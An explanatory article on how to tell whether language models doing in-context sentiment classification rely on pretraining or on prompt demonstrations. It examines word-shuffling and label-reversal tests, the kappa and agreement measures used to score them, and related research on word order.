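# Do language models rely on pretraining or on the examples in the prompt? Word-shuffling and sentiment-reversal tests

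## The question, the two tests and how their results are scored

In-context learning is a language model's ability to do a task from a few worked examples in its prompt, without any change to the model. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text, given everything before it. It learns to do this in pretraining, a long process in which developers adjust its weights (internal numbers, often billions of them) until it predicts a very large body of text well. Much of that text expresses opinions, so a pretrained model has been trained on plenty of praise and complaint before anyone asks it to sort reviews into good and bad.

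Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, fixed much of the vocabulary when they introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of that year. A worked example in the prompt is a demonstration. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a few-shot prompt contains several (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments, as many as would fit). The weights stay fixed throughout. Here is a four-shot prompt for film reviews:

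```
Classify the sentiment of each review as positive or negative.

Review: A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast.
Label: positive

Review: The plot drags and the jokes fall flat.
Label: negative

Review: Two hours of noise and bad dialogue.
Label: negative

Review: Beautifully shot and moving to the end.
Label: positive

Review: A tedious film with one good scene.
Label:
```

The first four reviews, each with its label, are the demonstrations. The fifth is the query, which the model has to classify. The label set is the set of answers that count, {positive, negative}.

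Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, wrote down a standard way to read off the answer. Call the demonstrated texts x₁ to xₖ, their labels y₁ to yₖ, the query x and the label set C. Then

answer = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

The model's answer is the label it gives the highest probability after the final "Label:". Without the demonstrations, the formula becomes argmax P(y | x), the zero-shot answer. This is the usual measure of the pretraining prior, the answer a model tends to give from pretraining alone. The measure is imperfect because a zero-shot prompt normally still has an instruction that names the task and the labels.

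Some researchers let the model write its answer instead. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, allowed up to three tokens (words or pieces of words), matched the first word to a label and discarded answers that matched no label. With Meta's LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct and no demonstrations, this removed 12.2% of the answers on IMDb film reviews, so the model's 92.4% accuracy covers only the remaining answers.

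### Two routes to the same answer

Suppose the model labels the query negative, as most people would. It could have reached that answer in two ways. It may have recognized an ordinary sentiment task from the layout and the words "positive" and "negative", and answered as it would have with no demonstrations. Or it may have learned from the four pairs which kind of text goes with which label, and applied that link to the fifth text. Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, describe this as a contrast between semantic priors and input–label mappings. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, draw much the same distinction between two abilities, which they call task recognition and task learning.

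When the demonstrations are labelled correctly, both routes lead to "negative", so a high score doesn't show which one the model used. Brown and colleagues had already noted in a footnote that their terms left open whether a model learns a new task from its demonstrations or recognises one from training.

The answer may also come from both sources, though not necessarily as an average of the two. Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) argue in *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?* that models chain together tasks they already know. In one of their examples, the text "cold movie" is labelled "bar" instead of "negative". A model could judge the text negative, which it can do from pretraining, and then replace "negative" with "bar", a rule that only the prompt supplies. This process fails if either pretraining or the demonstrations are taken away.

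The question also matters in practice outside film reviews. In *A Systematic Comparison of In-Context Learning Strategies for Peptide Property Prediction*, Zhao, Voinea and Mabesoone (2026) gave current models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, between 120 and 328 labelled peptides (short chains of amino acids) and had them predict the properties of new ones. A chemist looking for an unusual peptide would want to know whether such a prediction is based on the measurements in the prompt or on relationships from the published literature, because relying on the literature would bias the search towards what chemists already know. To find out, Zhao and colleagues changed every label in the prompt to a wrong one.

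### Shuffling the query, reversing the labels

Input shuffling scrambles the order of the words in the query and leaves the demonstrations unchanged. In the prompt above, the four labelled reviews stay the same, and the last review, which is the query, becomes, say, "tedious A with film good one scene." The experimenter compares the model's answers to many intact queries with its answers to the same queries shuffled.

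Label reversal instead switches the labels on the demonstrations and leaves their texts, the instruction and the query unchanged. "A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast" is now labeled negative, "The plot drags and the jokes fall flat" is labeled positive, and the other two labels switch as well. Researchers have mostly used the two tests separately, though Zheng, Zhao and Li (2025) ran both on the same data in *Reassessing the Role of Chain-of-Thought in Sentiment Analysis*.

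"Reversing the sentiment" can also mean rewriting a text so that its sentiment changes. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), crowd workers rewrote IMDb reviews this way, under instructions to keep the text coherent and to edit no more than necessary. One edit turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into "one of the wildest". The rewritten review gets a new, correct label. Unlike label reversal, which deliberately breaks the link between texts and labels, rewriting preserves that link, so the labels don't conflict with a model's prior.

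Random labels give the model no consistent rule to follow, because with two labels about half of the demonstrations are still correct by chance. Reversing every label does give it a consistent rule, the opposite of the usual one.

The label-reversal test is meant to show whether a model relies on its pretraining prior or on the demonstrations, by making the two favour opposite answers. For "A tedious film with one good scene", the prior favours "negative" and the reversed demonstrations favour "positive". If the model still answers "negative", it relied on its prior, and if it switches to "positive", it relied on the demonstrations.

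Shuffling seems meant to test reliance on pretraining by removing sentence structure, which a model learns to use in pretraining, while leaving the demonstrations intact. If the answers change, the model was presumably relying on its pretrained reading of the sentence. If they stay the same, it was more likely relying on the demonstrations. Later sections discuss whether either inference is sound.

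### Accuracy, agreement and kappa

Accuracy is the share of answers that match the correct label. Agreement is the share of items that get the same answer before and after the change, whether or not that answer is right. The two can differ widely. If a model scores 80% on 100 reviews both before and after shuffling, it may have made the same 20 mistakes each time, and agreement is then 100%. Or it may have got 20 reviews wrong before shuffling and a different 20 wrong after, so 40 answers changed and agreement is 60%.

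Raw agreement has a weakness of its own. A model that answers "positive" most of the time will often repeat itself by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two unrelated sets of answers would match if each kept its own proportions of positive and negative. A kappa of 1 means every answer stayed the same, 0 means the answers matched only as often as expected by chance, and a negative value means they matched less often than that.

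Suppose a model labels 70 of 100 reviews positive before the change and 70 after it, and that 80 reviews keep their label. The counts must then be these:

| | Positive after | Negative after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive before | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Negative before | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Observed agreement is 0.80. By chance, both runs would give "positive" for 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the reviews and "negative" for 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so expected agreement is 0.58. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.22 / 0.42, or about 0.52. The same result is 80% as observed agreement and 0.52 as kappa, so a reader who confuses the two measures will badly misjudge how stable the model was.

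Kappa is hard to interpret when a model gives the same answer to every review in a run. Suppose the first run labels 95 of 100 reviews positive and the second labels all 100 positive. Observed agreement is 0.95 and expected agreement is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0, also 0.95, so kappa is 0 even though 95 answers stayed the same. The result is 0 for any mix of labels in the first run, as long as the second run labels every review positive. If both runs label every review positive, observed and expected agreement are both 1, and kappa is undefined because the formula gives 0 divided by 0. Kappa is also 0 when every answer changes from positive in the first run to negative in the second, because observed and expected agreement are then both 0.

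Models could plausibly give the same answer to every item. *In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) gave six small models, with 0.8 to 8 billion weights, eight demonstrations that all carried the same label, then tested them on items whose correct answer was the other label. On the main task, telling dogs from cats, accuracy fell to 12% or less in every model. On a sentiment task, run on three of the models, accuracy was 84 to 100 percentage points lower than with balanced labels. A one-shot prompt also shows the model only one label, because it has only one demonstration. Liu's main experiments used eight demonstrations, so applying the result to one is an inference, but a kappa near 0 in a one-shot experiment is a reason to check how often the model gave each answer.

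### Which labels count as correct after a reversal

Studies score label reversal in two opposite ways, so the same behaviour can get a very low or a very high score.

Wei and colleagues reverse the labels in the demonstrations but keep the original test labels. A model that scores 80% with ordinary demonstrations drops to 20% if it switches every answer to follow the reversed ones, so low accuracy means that the model followed the demonstrations. Zhao and colleagues also left the test labels unchanged in their peptide experiments.

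Other researchers reverse the answer key as well as the labels in the demonstrations. Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, score models on how well they predict the replacement labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023), about a training method meant to make models treat labels as arbitrary symbols, does the same, so a model that follows the reversed labels perfectly scores 100%. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) also reverses the key in its label-flipping experiments. Under this convention, high accuracy means the model followed the demonstrations.

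The measures are easier to keep straight side by side. Take 100 reviews, half of them truly positive, and a model that gets 40 of each half right with ordinary demonstrations. After the reversal it might do any of the following:

| Behaviour after reversal | Accuracy, original labels | Accuracy, reversed labels | Agreement with earlier answers | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every answer | 80% | 20% | 100% | 1 |
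| Switches every answer | 20% | 80% | 0% | −1 |
| Answers at random | about 50% | about 50% | about 50% | about 0 |
| Always answers "negative" | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 |

None of the four measures distinguishes a model that guesses from one that always gives the same label (the last two rows). Counting how often each label came up would tell them apart.

When a task has two labels, accuracy against the original labels and accuracy against the reversed ones always add up to 100%, but with three labels they may not. Krishna Kumar reports both and calls the second prompt alignment. On SST-2, a two-label set of film-review sentences, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 47.4% against the original labels and 52.6% against the reversed ones after eight reversed demonstrations. On MNLI, where the model has to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, Krishna Kumar replaced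 each label with the next in a cycle. The scores were 58.9% and 27.0%, so about 14% of the answers matched neither set of labels. On a three-label task, low accuracy against the original labels is therefore weak evidence that a model followed the demonstrations, since it may just have been wrong.

Krishna Kumar also reports a "semantic override rate", the share of answers that match both the original label and the reversed label. This rate must be zero, because reversal makes the two labels differ for every item. Krishna Kumar takes the zero as evidence that small models cannot adopt reversed meanings, but a model that followed the reversed demonstrations perfectly would also score zero.

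## The 2025 study that ran both tests on sentiment analysis

Zheng and colleagues asked whether a language model needs anything like thought to grasp what a text means, a question related to the long philosophical debate over whether language and thought are independent or language constrains thought. As a stand-in for thought, they used chain-of-thought prompting, in which each demonstration includes some reasoning before its answer. The reasoning made very little difference to how well models judged sentiment. They then ran the shuffling and reversal tests and concluded from them that the models' handling of sentiment depends primarily on information from the demonstrations.

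The paper appeared in January 2025 and then in the proceedings of that year's ICIC, a conference on intelligent computing. It is useful because it applied both tests to the same models, using the same kind of reviews. The results show that demonstrations influence the answers, but not that demonstrations matter most.

### Reviews with mixed opinions

The reviews, of laptops and restaurants, come from SemEval, a long-running series of language-processing competitions with shared datasets. Annotators had marked the sentiment towards each feature a reviewer comments on, called an aspect. One laptop buyer, for instance, complains about the battery life, likes the price and ends by calling the machine great, so battery life counts as negative and price as positive. Zheng and colleagues asked for the overall sentiment of reviews with mixed sentiment, like this one, so a model couldn't succeed by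 finding one opinion and reporting it.

The aspect labels don't determine a review's overall sentiment, so the researchers had no ready-made correct answers and estimated them by weighted voting. Accuracy in this study therefore measures how often a model matches an estimate, which a sensible reader might well dispute for a review with one compliment and one complaint. Agreement doesn't have this problem, because it compares a model's answers only with the same model's other answers.

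Zheng and colleagues also separated explicit from implicit sentiment. *Causal Prompting for Implicit Sentiment Analysis with Large Language Models* (2025) defines explicit sentences as those that contain emotional words, and implicit ones as those that convey a feeling by describing facts. "The battery is awful" is explicit, and "the battery lasted forty minutes" is implicit. Implicit sentiment tends to be harder to classify. In *Implicit Sentiment Analysis Based on Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Duan and Wang (2024) tested Baidu's ERNIE-Bot-4 on 1,120 restaurant reviews and 638 laptop reviews from SemEval 2014. With their prompting method, its F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) was 75.27 on the restaurant reviews but 66.29 on implicit sentiment. Zheng and colleagues kept only reviews with mixed opinions, which leaves a smaller set than Duan and Wang's. They also added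 an emotional dataset they built themselves to the two public ones.

The study tested Google's Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights and Meta's LLaMA-3 with 8 billion. All four models date from 2024 and are small by current standards. Each prompt contained 1 to 18 demonstrations.

### Three ways to write out the reasoning

The chain-of-thought demonstrations came in three formats. Here they are for an invented review, "Lovely screen and weak speakers, but overall a great laptop":

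| Format | What follows the review in the demonstration |
|---|---|
| Full sentence | Because the screen is positive, the speakers are negative, therefore the overall sentiment is positive. |
| Sequence | The sentiment polarity of (screen, speakers) goes through (positive, negative) in sequence. And the overall sentiment is positive. |
| Arrows | positive -> negative -> positive |

All three formats give the aspect sentiments and then the overall sentiment, each with fewer words around them than the last. The arrow format doesn't name the aspects.

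None of this helped much. Zheng and colleagues also found that, with or without the reasoning, the models' generated text focused more on aspect terms, such as "battery life", than on sentiment. In later work on mathematics, *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues similarly found that recent strong models such as the Qwen2.5 series did no better with demonstrations that included written reasoning than when asked to reason without any demonstrations.

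The formats also matter for the reversal test because they put the sentiment of every aspect inside the demonstrations, where an experimenter can change it.

### Swapping neighbouring words

For the shuffling test, the researchers swapped the first word of the query with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on.

Qinghua Zhao, the second author of the 2025 study, had earlier co-written *Is word order considered by foundation models?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2024). That paper tested three families of models and found that they do take word order into account, more so in tasks that require reasoning than in tasks that mainly require world knowledge. The 2025 study cites it for its word-order method. A companion paper, *Word Order's Impacts* (2024), explains the swapping rule.

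The swap turns "The screen is lovely but the speakers are weak." into "screen The lovely is the but are speakers weak."

It reads badly, but no word has moved more than one place. "Lovely" is still close to "screen", "weak" is still close to "speakers", and the praise still comes before the complaint. This is probably the part of word order that matters most in a mixed review, since a reader needs to know which opinion belongs to which feature and which comes after the "but". A random shuffle of the whole sentence would usually destroy both kinds of information. *Word Order's Impacts* had ChatGPT put scrambled texts back in order and scored the results by their similarity to the originals. The average was 0.51 after neighbouring words had traded places and 0.41 after a shuffle of everything between the first and last word, so the swap does real damage, but less than the shuffle.

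The explicit reviews weaken the test further, because a model can often get the sentiment from a single word such as "great" or "awful", wherever it appears in the sentence.

### Reversing the aspect sentiments

For the reversal test, the researchers changed each positive aspect sentiment in the demonstrations to negative and each negative one to positive. Neutral has no opposite, so they changed it to either positive or negative.

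They took the idea from work on counterfactual prompting that began with Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's *Text and Patterns* (2022). They cite the 2023 version, which has Hermann as a third author. To make a counterfactual prompt, the experimenter copies an ordinary prompt and changes only one component. If the model does much worse with the copy, the component mattered.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh divided the reasoning in a demonstration into three components. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or the names of athletes. Patterns are the equations or fixed sentence structures that connect them, and text is the remaining language. Their main experiments used PaLM, a Google model with 62 billion weights. The tasks included school mathematics problems and a sports task, in which the model had to judge whether a sentence about an athlete was plausible. These are some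 of the shares of questions that it solved:

| Reasoning in the demonstrations | Mathematics | Sports |
|---|---|---|
| None, only answers | 10.11% | 71.08% |
| Ordinary | 27.37% | 93.67% |
| Symbols replaced with placeholders | 25.70% | 92.11% |
| Patterns removed | 21.46% | 79.01% |
| Patterns only | 10.01% | 74.13% |
| Wrong patterns | 24.39% | 46.02% |
| Text in an unusual word order | 23.22% | 68.26% |

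The row on wrong patterns is most like the sentiment reversal, because its demonstrations also contain false statements. In mathematics, these were false sums such as 5 + 3 = 7, and they lowered the model's score by only three percentage points. In sports, the reasoning in the demonstrations linked an activity to the wrong sport, and the score fell by slightly more than half, to just below the 50% that guessing would give. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh suggested that the model may have been actively producing wrong answers, as one would expect if it had picked up the false connection from the demonstrations.

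The same kind of change barely affected the model's performance on one task but ruined it on another, so it is risky to draw a general claim about what models depend on from one sentiment task. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh warned that counterfactual examples can mislead, and said that they relied only on differences that were consistent and systematic.

The study also used Cohen's kappa to check whether different prompts led to the same individual answers. Kappa was above 0.4, and in some cases above 0.61, between ordinary reasoning and reasoning with altered symbols. It was below 0.2 between prompts without reasoning and the altered prompts.

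### How many answers changed

In the shuffling test on explicit laptop reviews, mean agreement was 0.79 for Gemma-2 27B and 0.58 for Gemma-2 2B. The 2B model's agreement rose from 0.0 with one demonstration to 0.70 with twelve.

In the reversal test, mean agreement was 0.71 for the 27B model and 0.46 for the 2B model. This time, more demonstrations lowered the 27B model's agreement, from 0.81 with four to 0.69 with twelve.

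In the January 2025 version, Zheng and colleagues name Cohen's kappa as the measure for a different set of results but not for these. These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing the measure, because it greatly affects how many changed answers they imply.

Call the share of changed answers f. Raw agreement is then 1 − f. To work out kappa, suppose there are two labels, each making up half of the answers, and that as many answers switch from positive to negative as the other way round. Each run then still has half of each label, so expected agreement is 0.5:

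kappa = ((1 − f) − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 1 − 2f

A figure of 0.71 therefore means that 29% of the answers changed if it is raw agreement, and 14.5% if it is kappa. The other results convert in the same way:

| Gemma-2 result | Reported figure | Answers changed, if raw agreement | Answers changed, if kappa (two balanced labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27B, shuffling, mean | 0.79 | 21% | 10.5% |
| 2B, shuffling, mean | 0.58 | 42% | 21% |
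| 27B, reversal, mean | 0.71 | 29% | 14.5% |
| 2B, reversal, mean | 0.46 | 54% | 27% |
| 27B, reversal, 4 shots | 0.81 | 19% | 9.5% |
| 27B, reversal, 12 shots | 0.69 | 31% | 15.5% |

The last column assumes balanced labels, and real reviews may not oblige. There may also be a third answer, neutral. Rearranging the definition of kappa gives a version that covers these cases:

f = (1 − kappa) × (1 − expected agreement)

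If the three labels are equally common, expected agreement is one third, and a kappa of 0.71 means that about 19% of the answers changed. If a model calls 80% of the reviews positive in both runs and the rest negative, expected agreement is 0.68, and only about 9% of the answers changed. Expected agreement can't be less than zero, so the share of changed answers can't exceed 1 − kappa. Reversing the aspect sentiments therefore changed at most 29% of the 27B model's answers on average, whichever measure the researchers used.

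There are two reasons to suspect that the figures are kappa. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used kappa for the same sort of comparison, and the figure for the 2B model with one demonstration is 0.0. As raw agreement, 0.0 would mean that swapping neighbouring words in the query changed every answer. Even a model that guessed at random between two labels would give the same answer about half the time.

A score of 0.0 is much less surprising if it is a kappa, since a one-shot prompt could easily lead the model to give every review the same label, which makes kappa 0. Kappa also behaves erratically when one answer is merely very common. In an example from *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, human annotators gave almost every item a 4 or a 5. Expected agreement was therefore close to observed agreement, and small changes in either could swing kappa widely, even below zero.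 The researchers preferred Gwet's AC2, which is designed for such lopsided ratings.

The 2-billion-weight model, given only one demonstration, may also have failed to write a recognisable label, and the scoring script might have counted each failure as a disagreement. In that case, 0.0 could be raw agreement after all. A count of how often the model gave each label, and how often it gave none, would settle the question.

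The zero also affects the comparison between model sizes. If the 2B model's mean of 0.58 is an average over the different numbers of demonstrations, the zero lowers it considerably. With eight such settings, for example, leaving out the zero would raise the mean to 0.66, noticeably closer to the 27B model's 0.79.

### Do the models depend primarily on the demonstrations?

Suppose first that the reversal was complete, so that the overall label in each demonstration changed along with the aspects. A model that relied mainly on the demonstrations would then switch most of its answers, giving raw agreement close to 0 and kappa close to −1. The 27B model scored 0.71, so at least 71% of its answers stayed the same. That looks more like a model that relied mostly on its pretraining and sometimes followed the demonstrations.

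The 2B model's result is better evidence for the researchers' conclusion, but still not strong evidence. If 0.46 is raw agreement, 54% of its answers changed, but a model choosing at random between two labels in both runs would also change about half of its answers. If 0.46 is kappa, most of its answers probably stayed the same.

The fall in agreement from 0.81 to 0.69 is the best evidence that the demonstrations influenced the model's answers. Only the demonstrations differed between the original and reversed prompts, so they must have caused the changed answers, unless the model's output varies from run to run by itself. With three times as many demonstrations, the share of changed answers grew by a factor of about 1.6. (The factor is the same for raw agreement and for kappa, provided that expected agreement stayed about the same.) The strength of this evidence depends on the number of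 reviews. If the figures are raw agreement, chance could barely explain a drop of 0.12 on 100 reviews and would be very unlikely to explain it on 400.

The reversed demonstrations could have lowered agreement in two ways. The model may have learned the reversed link between sentiment and label and applied it to the query. Or it may have become less certain, since demonstrations that call a lovely screen negative are confusing, and twelve are more confusing than four. Counting how many of the changed answers went to the label that the reversed demonstrations favour would help tell these explanations apart.

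All of this assumed a complete reversal, and Zheng and colleagues leave that unclear. They describe replacing the aspect sentiments, without making plain what happened to the overall label. For the invented laptop review, the reversed demonstration could be either of these:

| | Screen | Speakers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | positive | negative | positive |
| Aspects reversed, overall label kept | negative | positive | positive |
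| Aspects and overall label reversed | negative | positive | negative |

If the overall label stayed the same, the demonstrations still pair each review with its original overall sentiment, and only the reasoning in between is wrong. A model that learned the task entirely from these pairs would be expected to keep its answers, and so would a model that ignored the demonstrations. An agreement of 0.71 would then be no evidence for or against dependence on the demonstrations.

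Mixed reviews weaken this version of the test further. The laptop review has one positive and one negative aspect, and after the reversal it still has one of each. A model that classifies overall sentiment by weighing good points against bad would find the same balance in the original and reversed demonstrations. Only a model that tracks which aspect got which label would detect the reversal.

Scrambling the query affected the answers less than reversing the demonstrations did, with means of 0.79 against 0.71 for the 27B model and 0.58 against 0.46 for the 2B model. This does not show that the models rely more on the demonstrations than on the query, because the two changes differ in strength. Moving each word by one place leaves most of a review's meaning recoverable, whereas the reversal contradicts every aspect sentiment in the demonstrations. Stability under shuffling also does not show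 that pretraining matters little, because even a model that does not use word order needs the association between "great" and praise, which comes from pretraining.

The 27B model's answers were more stable than the 2B model's under both shuffling and reversal. If stability under shuffling is a sign of reliance on the demonstrations, and stability under reversal is a sign of reliance on pretraining, then the 27B model relies on the demonstrations both more and less than the 2B model does, which is impossible. A simpler explanation fits both results: the larger model's answers are more stable whatever one changes in the prompt.

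## Evidence from shuffling words in the text to be classified

In the shuffling test, stable answers count as a sign that a model relies on its demonstrations. Most research on scrambled sentences used no demonstrations and instead tested whether language models use word order at all. That research suggests a simpler explanation for stable answers, which is that the words in most short reviews indicate the sentiment in any order.

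### What different shuffles destroy

Take the review "This is not bad, it is good." Ignoring the comma, here is one possible result of each common method:

| Method | Possible result | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Swap neighbouring words | is This bad not is it good | The rough position of every word |
| Shuffle groups of three words | This is not good bad it is | Short phrases, but not their sequence |
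| Shuffle pairs of words | it is good This is not bad | Half of the neighbouring pairs |
| Shuffle single words | good not is This it bad is | The words, and a few neighbours by luck |
| Swap two words of the same kind | This is not good it is bad | The grammar |

A gentler shuffle doesn't always preserve more of the meaning. Moving groups of three words by chance produces a fluent negative review. Swapping neighbouring words puts "not" after "bad" and nearer to "good", so the result also reads as a complaint. The effect of the swap depends on where the negation falls. In "The film was not bad at all", the same swap gives "film The not was at bad all", and "not" still comes before "bad".

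Even a random shuffle preserves some word order, especially in short texts. In a text of n words, the chance that a given word is still followed by the same word as before is 1/n. The phrase "not good" therefore stays intact in one shuffle in five for a five-word review, but only one in 25 for a 25-word review.

The eight words of the review "A warm, funny film with a wonderful cast" have 8! = 40,320 arrangements, and it is hard to find one that reads as a complaint. "A funny cast with a wonderful warm film" is odd but clearly praise. A classifier that counted the words and ignored their order would do well on this review.

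The same classifier must give "This is not bad, it is good" and "This is not good, it is bad" the same label, because they contain exactly the same words, so it gets one of them wrong. It has a similar problem with contrasts, since calling a laptop "slow but reliable" is more favorable than calling it "reliable but slow".

So whether shuffling changes the answers depends partly on how many reviews are like the first example and how many are like the second.

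### Fine-tuned models and film reviews, 2020–2022

The early evidence comes from fine-tuned models. Fine-tuning is further training on labelled examples of one task. Unlike in-context learning, it changes the model's weights. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three related models pretrained largely to fill in missing words. The tasks came from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that includes the SST-2 film reviews.

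They kept only sentences that a model had classified correctly, balanced the two labels and then shuffled. These are the percentages of answers that stayed correct, averaged over the three models and, for the shuffles, ten random runs:

| Task | Single words shuffled | Pairs shuffled | Groups of three shuffled | Two nouns swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is the review positive? | 84.0 | 88.4 | 90.6 | 97.8 |
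| RTE: does one text follow from another? | 75.7 | 81.9 | 85.2 | 85.9 |
| CoLA: is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7 | 54.0 | 56.4 | 71.8 |

The CoLA row is a useful control. Shuffling single words lowered these models' accuracy on that task almost to the 50% expected from guessing, mostly because they now called the sentences ungrammatical. This shows that they can detect a scrambled sentence when the task requires it, which sentiment classification usually doesn't.

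Since every answer was correct beforehand, accuracy after the shuffle is the same thing as agreement. Pham and colleagues also computed a sensitivity score:

s = (100 − p) / (100 − b)

Here p is the accuracy after shuffling and b is the accuracy of guessing, which is 50. For SST-2, s is (100 − 84.04) / 50, or 0.32. When the original answers are evenly split between two labels, Cohen's kappa equals 1 − s, which is 0.68 here.

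Individual words explain much of this stability. Pham and colleagues estimated how much each word contributed to a model's answer by hiding words and measuring the change in the model's confidence. On SST-2, the sentiment of the single most important word predicted the sentence's label at least 60% of the time. For example, RoBERTa labelled both "the film 's performances are thrilling" and the shuffled version, "'s thrilling film are performances the", positive with a confidence of 1.00.

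They argue that a model that truly understood language would reject such a scramble, or guess at random if it could not. This standard seems too strict for sentiment, since most people would also correctly call that scramble positive.

If single words carry the sentiment, answers should be less stable under shuffling when a review has no emotional words. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern when the prompt included demonstrations. After they swapped neighbouring words, mean agreement was 0.67 for explicit reviews, which contain emotional words, and 0.54 for implicit reviews, which do not.

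A word can also predict a label without expressing it. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (Kavumba, Takahashi and Oda, 2022) gives the example of a dataset whose negative reviews often contain "not". A model could then treat "not" as a sign of a bad review wherever it appears. Shuffling the words wouldn't affect this reliance on "not", even though it would lead the model to misclassify "This is not bad, it is good".

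Kavumba and colleagues ran their own experiments on COPA, in which a model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event. In one item, a host has cancelled a party, either because she worried that she would catch the flu or because she was certain she had it. RoBERTa chose correctly 78% of the time even when the words of both answers were scrambled. The researchers then separated the questions that most of their models could solve in scrambled form from the rest. After fine-tuning on eight examples, with the words in their normal order, RoBERTa scored 83.0% on the first group and 55.7% on the second, not far above guessing. The questions solved in scrambled form were therefore ones that a model could answer without properly understanding the text.

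### Pretraining on shuffled text

All these models had learned from normal text before anyone scrambled their test questions. Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, went further and pretrained RoBERTa on books and Wikipedia articles with the words of every sentence shuffled, so that no word stayed in its original place. Other versions kept groups of two, three or four words together. They then fine-tuned each model on ordinary text. On SST-2, the results were:

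| Pretraining text | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Normal sentences | 93.8 |
| Groups of four words shuffled within each sentence | 92.5 |
| Single words shuffled within each sentence | 90.4 |
| Words drawn at random from the whole collection | 83.2 |
| None | 82.0 |

Pretraining on normal text raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over no pretraining. Pretraining on shuffled sentences raised it by more than 8, or roughly 70% as much. Across the tasks scored by accuracy, shuffling lowered accuracy by an average of 3.3 points. Most of the benefit apparently came from learning which words tend to occur in the same sentence. That information survives shuffling within sentences but not drawing words at random from the whole collection.

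Much of what pretraining contributes to sentiment classification seems to be knowledge about words, such as the fact that "thrilling" often appears near "superb". A model can still use that knowledge when the query's words are shuffled.

The shuffled pretraining did harm the model's grammar. Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model chooses the correct singular or plural form of a verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject. The normal model chose correctly 91.2% of the time, while the one pretrained on fully shuffled sentences did so 59.0% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

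Fine-tuning on normal sentences might have taught the models what they needed to know about word order to classify the reviews. Sinha and colleagues therefore shuffled the fine-tuning sentences too, but kept the test sentences normal. Accuracy on SST-2 fell noticeably but could still exceed 80%. This suggests that word order helps with classifying film reviews, but a model can get most of them right without it.

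### Shuffled text still leaks word order

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that Sinha's models had learned more about word order than their training text seemed to allow. They trained a simple classifier to tell which of two words came first in an intact sentence, using a model's internal representations of those words. With 2,000 training examples, the classifier was right 81.5% of the time for the normally pretrained model, 66.0% for the one pretrained on shuffled words, and 50.4% for a model with no information about word positions.

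The main leak arose because the shuffle moved whole words before the software split them into tokens. The pieces of a long word therefore stayed together in order, and the model could learn from them that neighbouring positions belong together. Some words in short sentences also kept their original neighbours by chance. Shuffling the pieces themselves still left a faint signal, because some words are more common in short sentences than in long ones.

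Ravishankar and colleagues also found that the model pretrained on shuffled words scored 8.1 points lower on average than the normal one on several harder tasks that depend more on context. Some of these were Winograd problems, such as working out who "he" is in "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". Shuffling the words removes the information about which man did the explaining.

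The reply corrects the broad claim that word order hardly matters, but it doesn't overturn the result for film reviews. It also matters in practice for the prompt test, because a program that splits a query at the spaces and shuffles the parts leaves every word whole, including the emotional words that sentiment mostly depends on.

### Measuring what word order adds

Word order can be important to a language yet tell a reader little beyond what the words already make clear. For example, "Threw the rock Sam" can hardly mean that the rock threw Sam. This is the redundancy explanation, which Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) quantify in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*

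Their measure is the mutual information between a sentence S and its scrambled version T:

I(S; T) = average of log [ p(s | t) / p(s) ]

Here p(s) is the probability of the original sentence s before one knows anything about it, and p(s | t) is its probability once one has seen the scramble t. If the scramble nearly determines the sentence, the ratio is large and the original order was redundant. For one sentence, the corresponding quantity is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

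PMI = log₂ [ q(s | t) / p(s) ]

The true p(s | t) is unknown, so q estimates it using a model trained to put shuffled words back in order. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy trained Google's T5 for this on 100,000 Wikipedia sentences, each scrambled in six ways, and used an ordinary pretrained T5 to estimate p(s). On average, an imperfect reordering model makes the PMI estimate too low, which makes word order look more informative than it is.

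Rearranging the formula shows what the measure separates:

−log₂ p(s) = PMI + (−log₂ q(s | t))

The left side is the total information in the sentence, in bits. PMI is the part the words supply, and the last term is the part their order adds. A sentence with a probability of 1 in 2³⁰ carries 30 bits. If its words allow only one sensible order, q is 1, the PMI is 30 bits and order adds nothing. If they allow two equally likely orders, q is ½, the PMI is 29 bits and order adds one bit.

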